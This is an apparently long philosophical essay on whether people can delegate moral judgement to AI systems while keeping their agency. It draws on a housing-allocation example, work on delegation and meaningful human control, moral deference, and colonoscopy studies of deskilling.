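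Such patients may be willing to consider a person's feelings when asked and still fail to let those feelings affect what they do. Scheffer and colleagues tested whether thirteen of them avoided empathy. In each of forty rounds, participants chose whether to write about the feelings or the outward appearance of a refugee child in a photograph. The patients chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 37% for healthy people. The researchers had expected the patients to choose feelings less often than the others. With so few patients, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and people are seldom invited so clearly in everyday life to think about someone's feelings. In an earlier experiment that Scheffer and colleagues describe, participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy before playing a game with money. Healthy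 people gave more to partners who they thought were suffering, but patients did not.

### What a dissociation proves

Neuropsychologists speak of a dissociation when someone has lost one ability and kept another. A single case can wrongly suggest that the two abilities are separate, because the lost one may just be harder. Someone with a high fever, for example, may be able to chat but not to fill in a tax return. The evidence that two abilities are separate is stronger if other people show the reverse pattern. Researchers call the two patterns together a double dissociation.

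Alice Jones and colleagues reported something close to this in 2010. Boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what other people were thinking but said they felt little for victims of aggression. Autistic boys had trouble working out what people were thinking but reported normal concern for victims. This is good evidence that concern for people differs from understanding their thoughts. It also counts against treating autism in general as a lack of regard for others. No pair of conditions separates judgement from care this cleanly, since psychopathy and EVR's injury each seem to disturb some of both.

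Even a double dissociation does not prove that a person could have acquired one ability without the other. For example, an adult who becomes deaf can still talk, so hearing and speech are distinct abilities. But a child who is born deaf has great difficulty learning to speak, and the deafened adult's pronunciation may slowly deteriorate because she can't hear her mistakes.

Moral reasoning may depend on emotion in a similar way. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* notes that EVR had learned social norms and followed them for most of his life before his injury. Two young adults who had suffered frontal damage before they were sixteen months old had no such history. Both grew up in stable homes with well-adjusted siblings and had normal intelligence, but they lied, stole and showed no remorse. Unlike EVR, they also reasoned about moral dilemmas at about the level of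 a ten-year-old, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites research in which earlier injuries did less harm to general intellect than later ones, but more to social and moral reasoning.

These cases are rare, and brain injuries differ in more than the age at which they happen. But the cases suggest that EVR could reason about right and wrong without much help from his emotions only because they had helped him learn how.

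### Whether good judgement needs good character

Aristotle linked practical wisdom to good character as part of a longer argument for this kind of dependence. He allowed that people can be born with some good tendencies and not others, so someone may be naturally brave but not fair. He called these tendencies natural virtues, and compared a person who has them without understanding to a powerful body that moves without sight and falls heavily. He thought full virtue was different, and argued roughly as follows.

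1. Full virtue involves choosing well, which takes practical wisdom.
2. Practical wisdom requires virtue, because a bad character distorts a person's view of which goals are good.
3. Practical wisdom concerns life as a whole, so anyone who has it fully has all the virtues.

The conclusion seems to contradict experience, since most people know someone who is brave but unkind. Susan Wolf defended a qualified version in *Moral Psychology and the Unity of the Virtues* (2007). She argues that virtue involves knowing what matters, and that a person cannot fully understand how much one thing matters without understanding how much others do. To be perfectly generous, for instance, the officer would have to know when giving someone extra help is unfair to the next applicant. Wolf concludes that anyone who has one virtue perfectly must have the knowledge that all the others require. She does not claim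 that they must have the other virtues too, because someone may know what courage requires and still be too frightened to do it.

Neera Badhwar had already proposed a different limit in *The Limited Unity of Virtue* (1996). She thinks the virtues go together within one area of life but not across all of them, so a man may be wise and kind at work but neither at home. In *Disunity of Virtue* (2009), Gopal Sreenivasan rejects the assumption that a true virtue never leads anyone to act wrongly, which the strongest argument for unity relies on. If some moral considerations do not fall under any virtue, even a person with every virtue could make mistakes.

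Wolf's argument is persuasive about perfection, but separability concerns a normal standard, and an officer can be ordinarily generous with ordinary knowledge. Both claims can hold, because a person may have one capacity while another is weak, as the clinical cases suggest, and the weakness may still limit how well she uses the capacity she has. Even a very kind officer, for example, will help the wrong household if she misjudges who is in need.

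The table below applies this to all five capacities. Each row names a capacity the officer wants to exercise well, and its entries give a reason she needs each of the others. A question mark means she might manage without it. Most entries are based on reasoning about examples rather than on experiments.

All the other capacities need judgement, but it is doubtful whether any of them needs answerability, because someone whom nobody questioned could still decide carefully. Answerability does not clearly need authorship either, since a person who borrows a car owes its owner an explanation for a scrape that somebody else caused. The most important doubt is whether judgement needs care. Aristotle's argument implies that it does, but a Kantian would say that respect for duty could make the officer take the man's interests seriously even without care. Cases of psychopathy cannot settle this, because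 people who lack concern for others often seem to plan badly for themselves too.

| To exercise this well | Authorship | Judgement | Care | Answerability | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Authorship** | – | To tell which results belong to what she did | ? To want to find out what happened | ? To hear about results from those affected | To resist convenient excuses |
| **Judgement** | ? To learn from how her choices turn out | – | ? To give other people's interests their proper weight | ? To be more careful because someone may ask | To catch her own favouritism |
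| **Care** | Not needed, as she can care about people she has never affected | To know what would help | – | ? To learn when her help has missed the point | To stop sympathy for one person crowding out the rest |
| **Answerability** | ? To speak for the decision as her own | To have reasons to give | ? To acknowledge a hardship sincerely | – | To avoid inventing a better reason afterwards |
| **Self-regulation** | To see a fault as hers to correct | To know when she has checked enough | ? To have standards worth keeping | ? To learn of faults she cannot see | – |

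## What passes to a machine when a decision is delegated

The officer needs judgement to exercise her other capacities, but she may not have to do all the judging herself. Adults have always let other people decide some things for them and remained responsible adults. Whether a machine can decide things for her in the same way depends on what she hands over and what she keeps.

### Work, power and responsibility

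An officer who delegates a letting may hand over the work of comparing the households, the power to make the letting take effect, and the responsibility for it, together or separately. A trainee who summarises both households' files does some of the work but has no power. If the officer signs whatever the trainee proposes, the trainee in practice has most of the power, but the officer is still responsible for the result.

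*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as handing over authority, responsibility and accountability along with a task. This definition fits colleagues better than machines, which cannot take on a decision as their own. A council can give a system authority over lettings by connecting it to the right database. But if the officer in charge stops treating the lettings as her responsibility, the system does not take on that responsibility, and applicants have one fewer person to turn to.

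Tomašev and colleagues also recommend stricter limits when a task's effects can't be undone, and closer supervision when its results are hard to check. Letting a flat has both problems, because the council can hardly evict the family and rarely finds out that it made the wrong choice.

### Lawyers, trustees and ministers

A client who hires a lawyer normally keeps control of the aims. She decides whether to settle or plead guilty, and the lawyer decides which arguments to use. She also bears most of the consequences. If the lawyer misses a deadline, she may lose her case, though she can then sue him for negligence. The lawyer must still refuse to mislead the court, even if she insists.

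A trustee takes over much more. Suppose a grandmother puts money in trust for her grandchildren and lets the trustee decide which of them needs help. Unless she reserved the power to do so, she can't overrule him or take the money back. She is responsible for choosing him and for the terms she set, but he is responsible for what he does with the money. If he misuses it, the grandchildren can take him to court, and he may have to repay the loss himself.

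A minister keeps more of the responsibility. British officials make thousands of decisions in their ministers' names. The Court of Appeal accepted this practice in the *Carltona* case of 1943 because no minister could make every decision personally. In 1954, after officials had mishandled the sale of farmland at Crichel Down, the home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, said that a minister must defend an official who followed his policy. A minister need not defend conduct he did not know about and disapproves of, he added, but must still account to Parliament for what went wrong.

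| Delegate | What the delegate decides | What stays with the person who delegates | Main protection against a bad delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | How to pursue the client's aims | The aims and most of the consequences | Professional duties and claims for negligence |
| Trustee | How to use the money | The choice of trustee and the original terms | Court action by the people who should benefit |
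| Minister's official | Individual cases | The policy and the duty to answer to Parliament | Discipline, and colleagues who object |

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, explain why this last arrangement needs officials who are moral agents. Max Weber's ideal official carries out an order as though he agreed with it, and in return gets little blame for the result. But a department also needs officials who will question a bad instruction or report wrongdoing, and whose fear of losing their jobs gives the rules some force. Schmitz and Bryson call arrangements in which responsibility is lost between people and machines "ethics sinks". They attribute these to design choices and think institutions can avoid them by keeping clear lines of human accountability.

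Many of the protections in these examples would also work with a machine. A council can limit what a system may decide, keep records, hear appeals and switch the system off. It can buy insurance to replace the trustee's duty to repay, and choose a model that refuses some improper instructions. But it cannot reproduce the delegate's own duty to the people affected. A grandmother who chose a trustee carefully can truthfully say that the theft was his wrong and not hers. A head of housing who chose a system carefully may not be at fault either, but she cannot call the system the wrongdoer.

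The minister is therefore the closest precedent, because he remains answerable even when an official made the mistake. But he can ask the official why she did it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that delegation between people depends on conversations like this. A manager can ask whether a subordinate sees why something matters, and correct her if she does not. An AI agent has not absorbed the values of a profession by working in it, and talking to it may not change how it acts next time. A current chatbot could probably explain sensibly to the head of housing why stairs matter, but that would not guarantee that it gave stairs the right weight in the next letting.

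Baum and colleagues propose that people write down in advance the rules and values an AI agent should follow and the conditions under which it must refer a case to a person. People should then review what the agent did and revise the instructions. The council might, for example, require the system to refer any applicant who cannot leave home unaided. This rule would have helped the man if someone had thought to include it before his form arrived.

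### The argument that judgement can be delegated

Someone who wants the officer to delegate her judgement and keep her agency could argue as follows.

1. Judgement is distinct from authorship, care, answerability and self-regulation.
2. A machine may judge individual cases as well as a person does, or better.
3. A person can choose the policy that the machine follows and answer for it.
4. A person can therefore delegate judgement and keep her agency.

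The capacities are conceptually distinct, and the clinical cases give some evidence that they are also distinct in people. But the officer's other capacities depend on her judgement, so the argument requires the further assumption that a machine's judgement can sometimes replace hers.

The claim about machines sets a modest standard, because people often judge badly. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) notes that fear makes an outcome seem more likely, and that racist intuitions can distort the judgements of people committed to equality. Machines have biases too. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which language models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas even when the researchers reworded the question so that "no" meant the opposite choice. An officer who asked such a model whether the man should have the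 flat, and then whether the family should, might get "no" both times.

Newer models may not share this habit, but testing them is difficult. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that most tests check whether a model's verdicts match people's, and argue that this may not measure moral competence. A model could match officers' past choices on a thousand complete files and still fail on a file where the important fact is missing. Even so, the claim is only that a machine *may* judge as well as a person, and denying this for every kind of case would be rash.

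The minister is a precedent for the claim about policy, and Kiener's account explains how a person could take on the duty to answer. But choosing a policy also takes judgement, as the choice between counting households and counting people showed. The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a person can delegate judgement about individual cases if she keeps her judgement about the policy.

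This still covers most of a housing officer's daily work, so delegating it may leave her with very little. If councillors choose the policy and the system applies it, the councillors may keep their full agency while the officer only passes on the results.

### The argument from understanding

The opposing argument starts from what the man needs when he rings the council.

1. To answer well for a decision, a person must understand the reasons for it.
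2. People come to understand such reasons by judging.
3. A person who delegates the judging therefore cannot answer well.

Philosophers have examined this kind of understanding in a debate about moral deference, which means adopting a moral verdict because a trusted source gives it. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. She asks a friend she knows to be reliable instead of thinking the questions through, and when the friend says eating meat is wrong, she believes it.

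Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but Eleanor does not understand why. To understand, she would have to be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons herself, and do the same in similar cases where the reasons differ slightly. An officer who trusts a reliable ranking is in Eleanor's position. The officer may know that the family should have the flat but be unable to say whether the answer would change if the man's building had a lift.

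*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) surveys other explanations of what might be wrong with deference, such as damage to a person's character. Paulina Sliwa's *In Defence of Moral Testimony* (2012) replies to critics of deference that people often have good reason to take moral advice, for example because they know they are biased or because someone else has more experience. An officer who knows that she favours polite applicants may do better to trust a fair colleague than to think harder on her own.

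Sliwa also disputes Hills's account of understanding in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*. She describes moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. On her view, an officer who grew up in a damp flat might understand the family's situation better than a colleague who explains it more fluently.

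Sliwa makes a good case that deference can be sensible. The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2013) similarly grants that relying on reliable testimony often falls short of the ideal, but finds no proof that it is bad. Neither point helps the man much, because Eleanor's lack of understanding mainly affects Eleanor, whereas the officer owes other people an explanation. To give one, the officer needs at least some of the abilities on Hills's list, whether or not understanding consists of them.

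The claim that understanding comes from judging is the weaker part of the argument. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferring to a speaker from working something out with the speaker's help, and argues that the second can provide moral understanding. A trainee might come to understand a letting without having reached the verdict herself, provided she follows the reasoning as an experienced officer talks her through it, just as a student can learn from a worked example in mathematics.

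### A delegate that is never wrong

Suppose that the ranking system never makes a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) discuss a proposal that comes close to this, which they call "exhaustive enhancement". People would leave all their moral decisions to a superior machine and follow its instructions. Lara and Deckers raise five objections: people disagree about which ethical theory the machine should use, its designers or circuits may fail, it cannot be a moral agent, moral progress would stop, and morality itself would die.

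If the machine is never wrong, faults in its circuits cannot mislead anyone, and there is also less reason to worry about moral progress. People who followed such a machine in 1800 would have stopped owning slaves, but without necessarily understanding why slavery was wrong, so only their conduct would have improved.

Lara and Deckers support their claim about agency with a story about Geoff, who likes eating mussels and finds some unfamiliar animals that resemble them. As he is about to boil one, it speaks to him. Geoff may be touched and put the pan away, but they argue that a computer would still treat the animal as a mussel because it relies on features someone specified in advance. This describes older programs better than current language models, which would probably notice that a talking mussel was unusual. Whether a machine could be touched is a separate question, and it might give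 the right verdict even if it couldn't.

The man rings and asks why he lost. If the system provides only verdicts, the officer can tell him that it is never wrong, so the family had the stronger claim. This is the strongest possible version of "I had good grounds to trust it", because it is conclusive evidence that the letting was justified. But the man still does not learn what counted against him, or what would have to change for him to come first. The argument from understanding therefore holds even when every verdict is right.

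Suppose instead that the system also gives its true reasons in plain language. The officer reads both files, follows the reasons, and could apply them to another pair of households. She can now tell the man why he lost, although she did not make the choice. This counts against the claim that only someone who judged the case can answer well. But she had to use her own judgement to follow the reasons, so she could not have delegated all of it.

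Somebody would also have to find out that the system was never wrong. If people checked 300 lettings and found no mistakes, the system might still be wrong in 1% of cases, because a system with that error rate would pass the test about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The people checking would need good judgement about lettings to recognise a mistake.

Some decisions may have no single right answer. If two households have equally strong claims to a council home, letting it to either is acceptable, and even a perfect judge could only report the tie. The council would then have to choose or draw lots. A system that hid the tie and named one household would have made that choice for the council without making any mistake.

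### Advisers that recommend and advisers that ask

Giubilini and Savulescu propose an artificial moral advisor that helps people apply values they already hold. Someone who wants to protect the environment, for example, may not know which bin to put a paper cup in. The advisor would gather the facts, compare the options with her values and recommend the one that fits them best. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that this respects her autonomy, and even increases it, because her actions would match her values more closely.

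They modelled the advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts, has no personal interests and is always consistent. Firth's observer gives the same verdict for everyone, whereas the advisor's verdict depends on whose values it has. Moral experts would set some limits, such as preventing the advisor from recommending theft.

An adviser like this can also give a person reason to examine her principles. Giubilini and Savulescu give the example of a utilitarian, someone who believes in doing as much good as possible, whose adviser tells her to give half her income to charity. After examining her principles, she might give a third instead, or decide that she is not a utilitarian after all.

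The proposal is most convincing when the user knows what she values and lacks only facts. Many people have no explicit moral theory, so the advisor would question them about examples and infer their principles from the answers. The machine would then also be helping to decide what their values are. An officer who put the family first in one example only because of the cough might find that she had adopted a rule of counting people. She also allocates flats on the council's behalf, so following her own values more consistently could be a fault.

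Lara and Deckers prefer an assistant that works like Socrates, helping people reach their own conclusions through dialogue. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) argues that AI would be better than human teaching at improving people morally only if it aimed to increase their capacity to decide reflectively. According to an interview in Nautilus, systems that recommend the best action, by contrast, will not improve a person's ability to make decisions.

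In the housing case, the artificial moral advisor might recommend the family, while a Socratic assistant would ask the officer how the man gets out of his flat. She would still have to find out and decide what the answer meant. The choice of questions also affects her decision, since asking only about the children would steer her towards the family. Answering questions takes time, so an officer with ninety seconds for each letting would probably prefer a recommendation.

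People can also treat an adviser of either kind as a judge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes groups of conversations in which users repeatedly asked whether they were wrong or selfish and accepted the verdict without examining it. Some said that the model was better than they were at "the moral math", and some confronted relatives or cut off contact because of what it told them. Something had gone wrong in these conversations, so they do not show how common such deference is, and *The social consequences of AI delegation* calls the evidence for actual delegation uneven. The conversations do suggest that an assistant designed to ask questions would sometimes have to resist a user who only wants an answer.

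### Tracking and tracing

Some philosophers ask what it takes for people to keep control of a machine that acts without them. This question arose in debates about autonomous weapons, where many governments wanted "meaningful human control" but few could define it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that involving a person is not enough if the machine operates too fast or on too large a scale for that person to intervene effectively.

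Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the most influential answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They extended Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility from a person's own decision-making to the machines through which people act. They adapted reasons-responsiveness into a condition they call tracking, and the requirement that the decision-making mechanism be the person's own into one they call tracing.

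A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must do so across different situations, so a good record is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A housing system that treats a short stay in hospital as a sign of good health has the same fault. The council could test for such faults by copying the man's file, changing the copy to say that his building has a lift, and checking whether the system then rates his need for the flat lower, as it should.

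Passing this test may not be enough. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which concern the immediate action, from distal ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may brake correctly for every pedestrian but not respond to its owner's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. A ranking may likewise respond to every fact on the form but not to the council's aim of keeping frail people near those who look after them.

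The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it is capable of and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group has both kinds of understanding, so nobody meets the condition. In a council, the supplier's engineers might know that the system handles hospital patients badly, while the head of housing expects to answer for the lettings but has never heard of the problem.

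Tracing may also lead to someone other than the person at the controls. If a pilot's collision-avoidance system fails even though he made the checks he reasonably could, responsibility may lie with the engineers and inspectors he relied on. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible.

Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good decisions. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians because he does not care about the difference, he is still in control of it. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone can answer to a person affected by the decision. An engineer in another city could meet the tracing condition without knowing that this person exists.

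### Back to the four degrees

*What does “delegation” mean in LLM use* (Mühlhoff, 2026) summarises a classification of language model use based on how much judgement a person delegates to the model and how much epistemic control she keeps, meaning control over the knowledge on which the result depends. Mühlhoff applies it to automated grading in schools and to the ending of contracts by public authorities. He argues that using a language model is defensible only if the model remains a tool, so that people keep epistemic control, judge independently, and can justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, delegation risks becoming what he calls moral abdication.

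Mühlhoff treats prompts, the instructions people type, as evidence of how they have divided the work between themselves and the machine. The officer might ask a chatbot to list the health information in each file, or she might ask it to choose a household and write to the other one. She could type either request in one line, but the second would delegate both the choice and the reply to the household that wasn't chosen.

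The table applies both accounts to the degrees of delegation in the housing case.

| Degree | Judgement delegated | What epistemic control requires | Tracking fails if | Tracing should lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Selecting the facts | The officer can open the full files | The summary leaves out the stairs and she does not notice | The officer |
| Recommendation | Selecting and a first weighing | She also knows what the ranking counts | The ranking ignores the stairs and she follows it anyway | The officer, if she understands the ranking's limits |
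| Decision subject to approval | The choice, unless she rejects it | She also has time to compare the households | Neither the selection nor her check responds to the stairs | The officer, if she can really reject it, and otherwise the head of housing |
| Decision without review | The whole individual case | The council tests samples and investigates complaints | The stairs make no difference to the letting | The head of housing |

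A person can delegate more judgement without losing epistemic control. An officer who receives only a summary has delegated little judgement, but if she cannot open the files, she cannot discover that the summary left out the stairs. A colleague who receives a ranking together with both files has delegated more, but may be better placed to decide well and explain the result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to disagree with Mühlhoff about decisions that no person reviews. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control a system without approving each action, especially if they restrict the situations in which it operates, as a city might by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. Mühlhoff requires independent judgement, which seems to rule this out unless it is enough for people to judge the policy and test samples of the decisions.

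Letting a system decide by itself may be enough for only some decisions. A council could let a system issue parking permits this way, because a resident who is refused one can read the rule and see whether it applies to him. When the council is deciding who gets a home, an applicant who comes second needs a person who can read his file, tell him why, and change the outcome if the reason is wrong.

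## Whether unused moral capacities decline

An officer who has compared hundreds of households can often tell when a ranking is wrong. If the system makes the lettings, she will get little practice, and the officers who replace her may never have chosen between two households. The work seems likely to suffer, as a pianist's playing does when she stops practising.

In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) developed this idea into an argument about soldiers and autonomous weapons. She called the danger moral deskilling, which the technology ethicist Brian Patrick Green defines as becoming less skilled at making moral decisions because of a lack of experience and practice.

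1. People acquire moral skill by making moral decisions repeatedly, with guidance and correction.
2. When machines make those decisions, people get less of this practice.
3. Without practice, a skill weakens in those who have it, and newcomers never acquire it.
4. Delegating moral decisions to machines therefore reduces people's moral skill, unless they practise in some other way.

Vallor gives the example of a person who must approve or reject the counterattacks that a cyber-defence system proposes. To overrule the system sensibly, he needs to be good at such decisions, which takes practice and correction from experts. But the system now makes the decisions he would have practised on. Approving its decisions doesn't train him well, because supervisors of automated weapons may have a fraction of a second for each decision, or hundreds of machines to watch.

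Vallor thinks that losing moral skill would be regrettable even if machines made better decisions, much as people regret the loss of handicrafts that factories made unnecessary. She does not claim the loss is certain, because whether a technology deskills people is "an empirical question" that depends on how they use it. Computers relieved many office workers of filing and gave them more demanding work, and in the 1920s some people wrongly feared that the telephone would ruin the capacity for moral interaction. She also accepts that decision trees and legal templates can deskill people without any automation. An officer who has always added up points on a form has less judgement to lose when a ranking system is introduced.

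### Whether the capacities are skills

Vallor follows Aristotle in holding that virtue requires more than skill. Someone may know how to break bad news kindly but not bother to do it. The argument from practice therefore applies only to the parts of the five capacities that are skills.

The idea that unused capacities decline fits judgement best, because spotting the important fact in a file and knowing when to stop asking questions both seem to improve with practice. Self-regulation depends partly on habits, such as rereading the losing file, and habits can lapse. Explaining a decision to an angry man also takes practice, but being open to his question depends mostly on willingness. Care is not a skill, though an officer who is out of practice may get worse at guessing what people need. Authorship doesn't depend on practice either, but an officer who makes few decisions may lose the habit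 of wondering what happened to the people affected.

Shepherd, in *Practical structure and moral skill*, raises a different doubt about the first premise. He distinguishes moral competence, which most adults have, from moral skill, the capacity to act excellently even in difficult cases. The difference is like that between a parent who plays ice hockey at weekends and a professional. Research on expertise suggests that long experience alone does not produce skill. People also need a well-defined task, the motivation to improve, feedback, and many chances to refine what they do. Shepherd thinks everyday life rarely provides clear feedback on moral decisions. Other people's approval is an unreliable guide because they may approve of the wrong things. An officer's manager, for example, may praise her for clearing the list quickly.

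If Shepherd is right, twenty years of lettings may have made the officer more confident without making her much better, and she would lose less to a ranking system than Vallor's argument suggests. Matt Stichter, who regards virtues as skills, replies that moral education should aim at competence, for which feedback on obvious wrongdoing may be enough. Shepherd answers that this abandons the claim about skill. But a council could reasonably settle for competence, and should worry if its officers were losing even that.

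### Practice at home

Shepherd's account suggests that the moral decisions adults make outside work only partly replace the practice they lose at work, because skills transfer poorly between different kinds of activity. He imagines an excellent ski patroller, who is brave and calm with injured people, swapping jobs with an excellent professor, who knows how to handle power over students. Each would lack moral as well as technical skills that the other's job requires.

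The officer might spend an evening deciding which of her daughters gets the larger bedroom. She knows both girls, hears the loser's complaint at once and can make them swap next year. This is good practice in listening, apologising and keeping her temper, but it gives her little practice in noticing that a stranger's file mentions a flight of stairs, or in making a choice she cannot reverse.

When a moral skill transfers little to other settings, losing it also does little damage there. If skill at letting flats hardly helps the officer at home, losing it need not make her a worse mother. So Vallor's argument is more convincing about particular professions than about a general moral decline. The risk would be wider if people also delegated decisions at home, for instance by asking a chatbot to settle their quarrels.

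### The colonoscopy studies

The closest measured case of such a loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look through the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. After that, the software switched on automatically on some days and was off on others.

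The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software. They compared 795 from about three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, leaving out the first hundred procedures at each centre while the doctors got used to it. The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards, when working without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

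Patients in the later group were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but slightly more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower in the later group. However, they found no measurable change in the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, so something else may have changed at the same time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, a different mix of patients and the season as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Doctors may also have looked less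 carefully because they were busier. The study includes 1,382 colonoscopies from the later period, counting those done with the software, compared with 795 from the earlier one.

Even if the software was responsible, the doctors were still getting practice without it, because they performed almost half of the later procedures unaided. Romańczyk suggested to Fortune (2025) that they had come to rely on it too much. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less actively when working without the software. She would then be using her capacity less, but would not necessarily have lost it. Three months also seems a short time to lose an ability built over decades.

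A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors from November 2021 to June 2025, before they used detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| | Poland | Norway, less experienced doctors | Norway, experienced doctors |
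|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 19, all experienced | 7 | 6 |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before the software | 28.4% | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| While using it | Not part of the main comparison | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| Without it afterwards | 22.4% | 36.3% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Their rate without it looked higher at the end than at the start, but the difference disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and between doctors. Three of the seven had also performed fewer than thirty colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed. The software had not helped them, so they may never have depended on it.

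The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The margin of error in the Norwegian study allows for a fall of about five percentage points among experienced doctors, close to the Polish estimate of six. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing tiny growths, as the steady number of advanced adenomas might suggest, the Norwegian study could have missed the same effect. Together, the studies suggest that a rapid loss of skill is possible but far from inevitable.

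### From detecting polyps to making moral decisions

Searching a bowel for adenomas and reading a housing file both require a person to notice a detail that nothing has marked as important. In either task, the person may search less carefully once software does the marking. The Polish result therefore gives some reason to worry about the first step of judgement.

The Norwegian result gives much less reason to worry about the other capacities. No laboratory can confirm that the stairs matter more than the damp, as it can confirm that a growth is an adenoma. The doctors also didn't have to weigh one patient's interests against another's or explain the decision to the patient who lost out. A person may get slower at spotting facts and still weigh them just as fairly, or grow careless about fairness and still spot facts as well as ever, so the result offers little reassurance about moral skill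 either.

There is little empirical research on moral deskilling. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 937 papers, of which 584 reported data. Only 21 of those concerned AI, and most of the 21 relied on self-reports. The reviewers looked only for harms and did not grade the quality of the papers, so their collection would, if anything, exaggerate the danger. Yet on moral deskilling they found mostly conceptual work and narrative reviews.

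The only classroom study the reviewers cite, Ivanov (2023), found a modest statistical path from AI to students' development. The reviewers consider this consistent with AI displacing human contact and reflection. The study was quasi-experimental, without full random assignment, so the students may have differed in other ways. "Development" is also much broader than moral skill.

Long-term studies would be more informative, but most of those in the review followed infants and preschool children, and mainly concerned television or total screen time. The Norwegian trial is newer and followed adults, but it measured polyps rather than moral skill. Humanising Machine Intelligence's *TWCF Project Description* outlines a project at the Australian National University that treats automation's effect on moral skill as an open question. A council could help answer it by testing its officers on old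 files, each with one easily overlooked problem, before introducing a ranking system and every year afterwards. If a neighbouring council without such a system ran the same tests, researchers could separate the system's effect from other changes.

### Losing a capacity and never acquiring it

Experienced officers and their successors face different risks. An officer who has let flats for twenty years may lose some skill, but people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. A trainee who has only ever approved selections has nothing to relearn. The difference resembles that between EVR, who kept his moral reasoning after his brain injury, and the two patients injured in infancy, except that a trainee can still start practising at any time. Charles Ess, who writes on digital ethics, sees the extreme case in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people do not suffer from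 their lack of freedom because they have forgotten, or never learned, what pursuing autonomy involves.

The colonoscopy research gives no sign that assistance prevents trainees from learning. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did no worse after the detection software was removed than before it was introduced. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors' later independent work and reported better results from those who had trained with such software. However, six doctors is a very small sample, and the Norwegian doctors had already worked alone, each having performed at least a hundred colonoscopies before the study began.

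Children who grow up delegating are a harder case, and researchers know least about them. Almost all the AI studies in Žnidarič and colleagues' review involve adults and university students. Most children will still quarrel over toys and have to apologise, which should give them the basic competence that Shepherd describes. But they might miss the less comfortable practice of working out what they have done to someone and putting it into words. A fourteen-year-old who has hurt a friend could ask a chatbot whether she was in the wrong and what to write, and then send its message. Her friend would get a good apology, but she would have done little of that work herself. This would hardly matter once, but it might if she did it several hundred times.

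### Passive recipients

The philosopher John Danaher argues more broadly in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019) that robots and AI could reduce both people's ability and their willingness to act as responsible moral agents. People would increasingly become moral patients, who receive the benefits that machines provide but do little to bring them about. Danaher thinks this would undermine something basic to modern politics, because liberal democracies assume that their citizens are agents.

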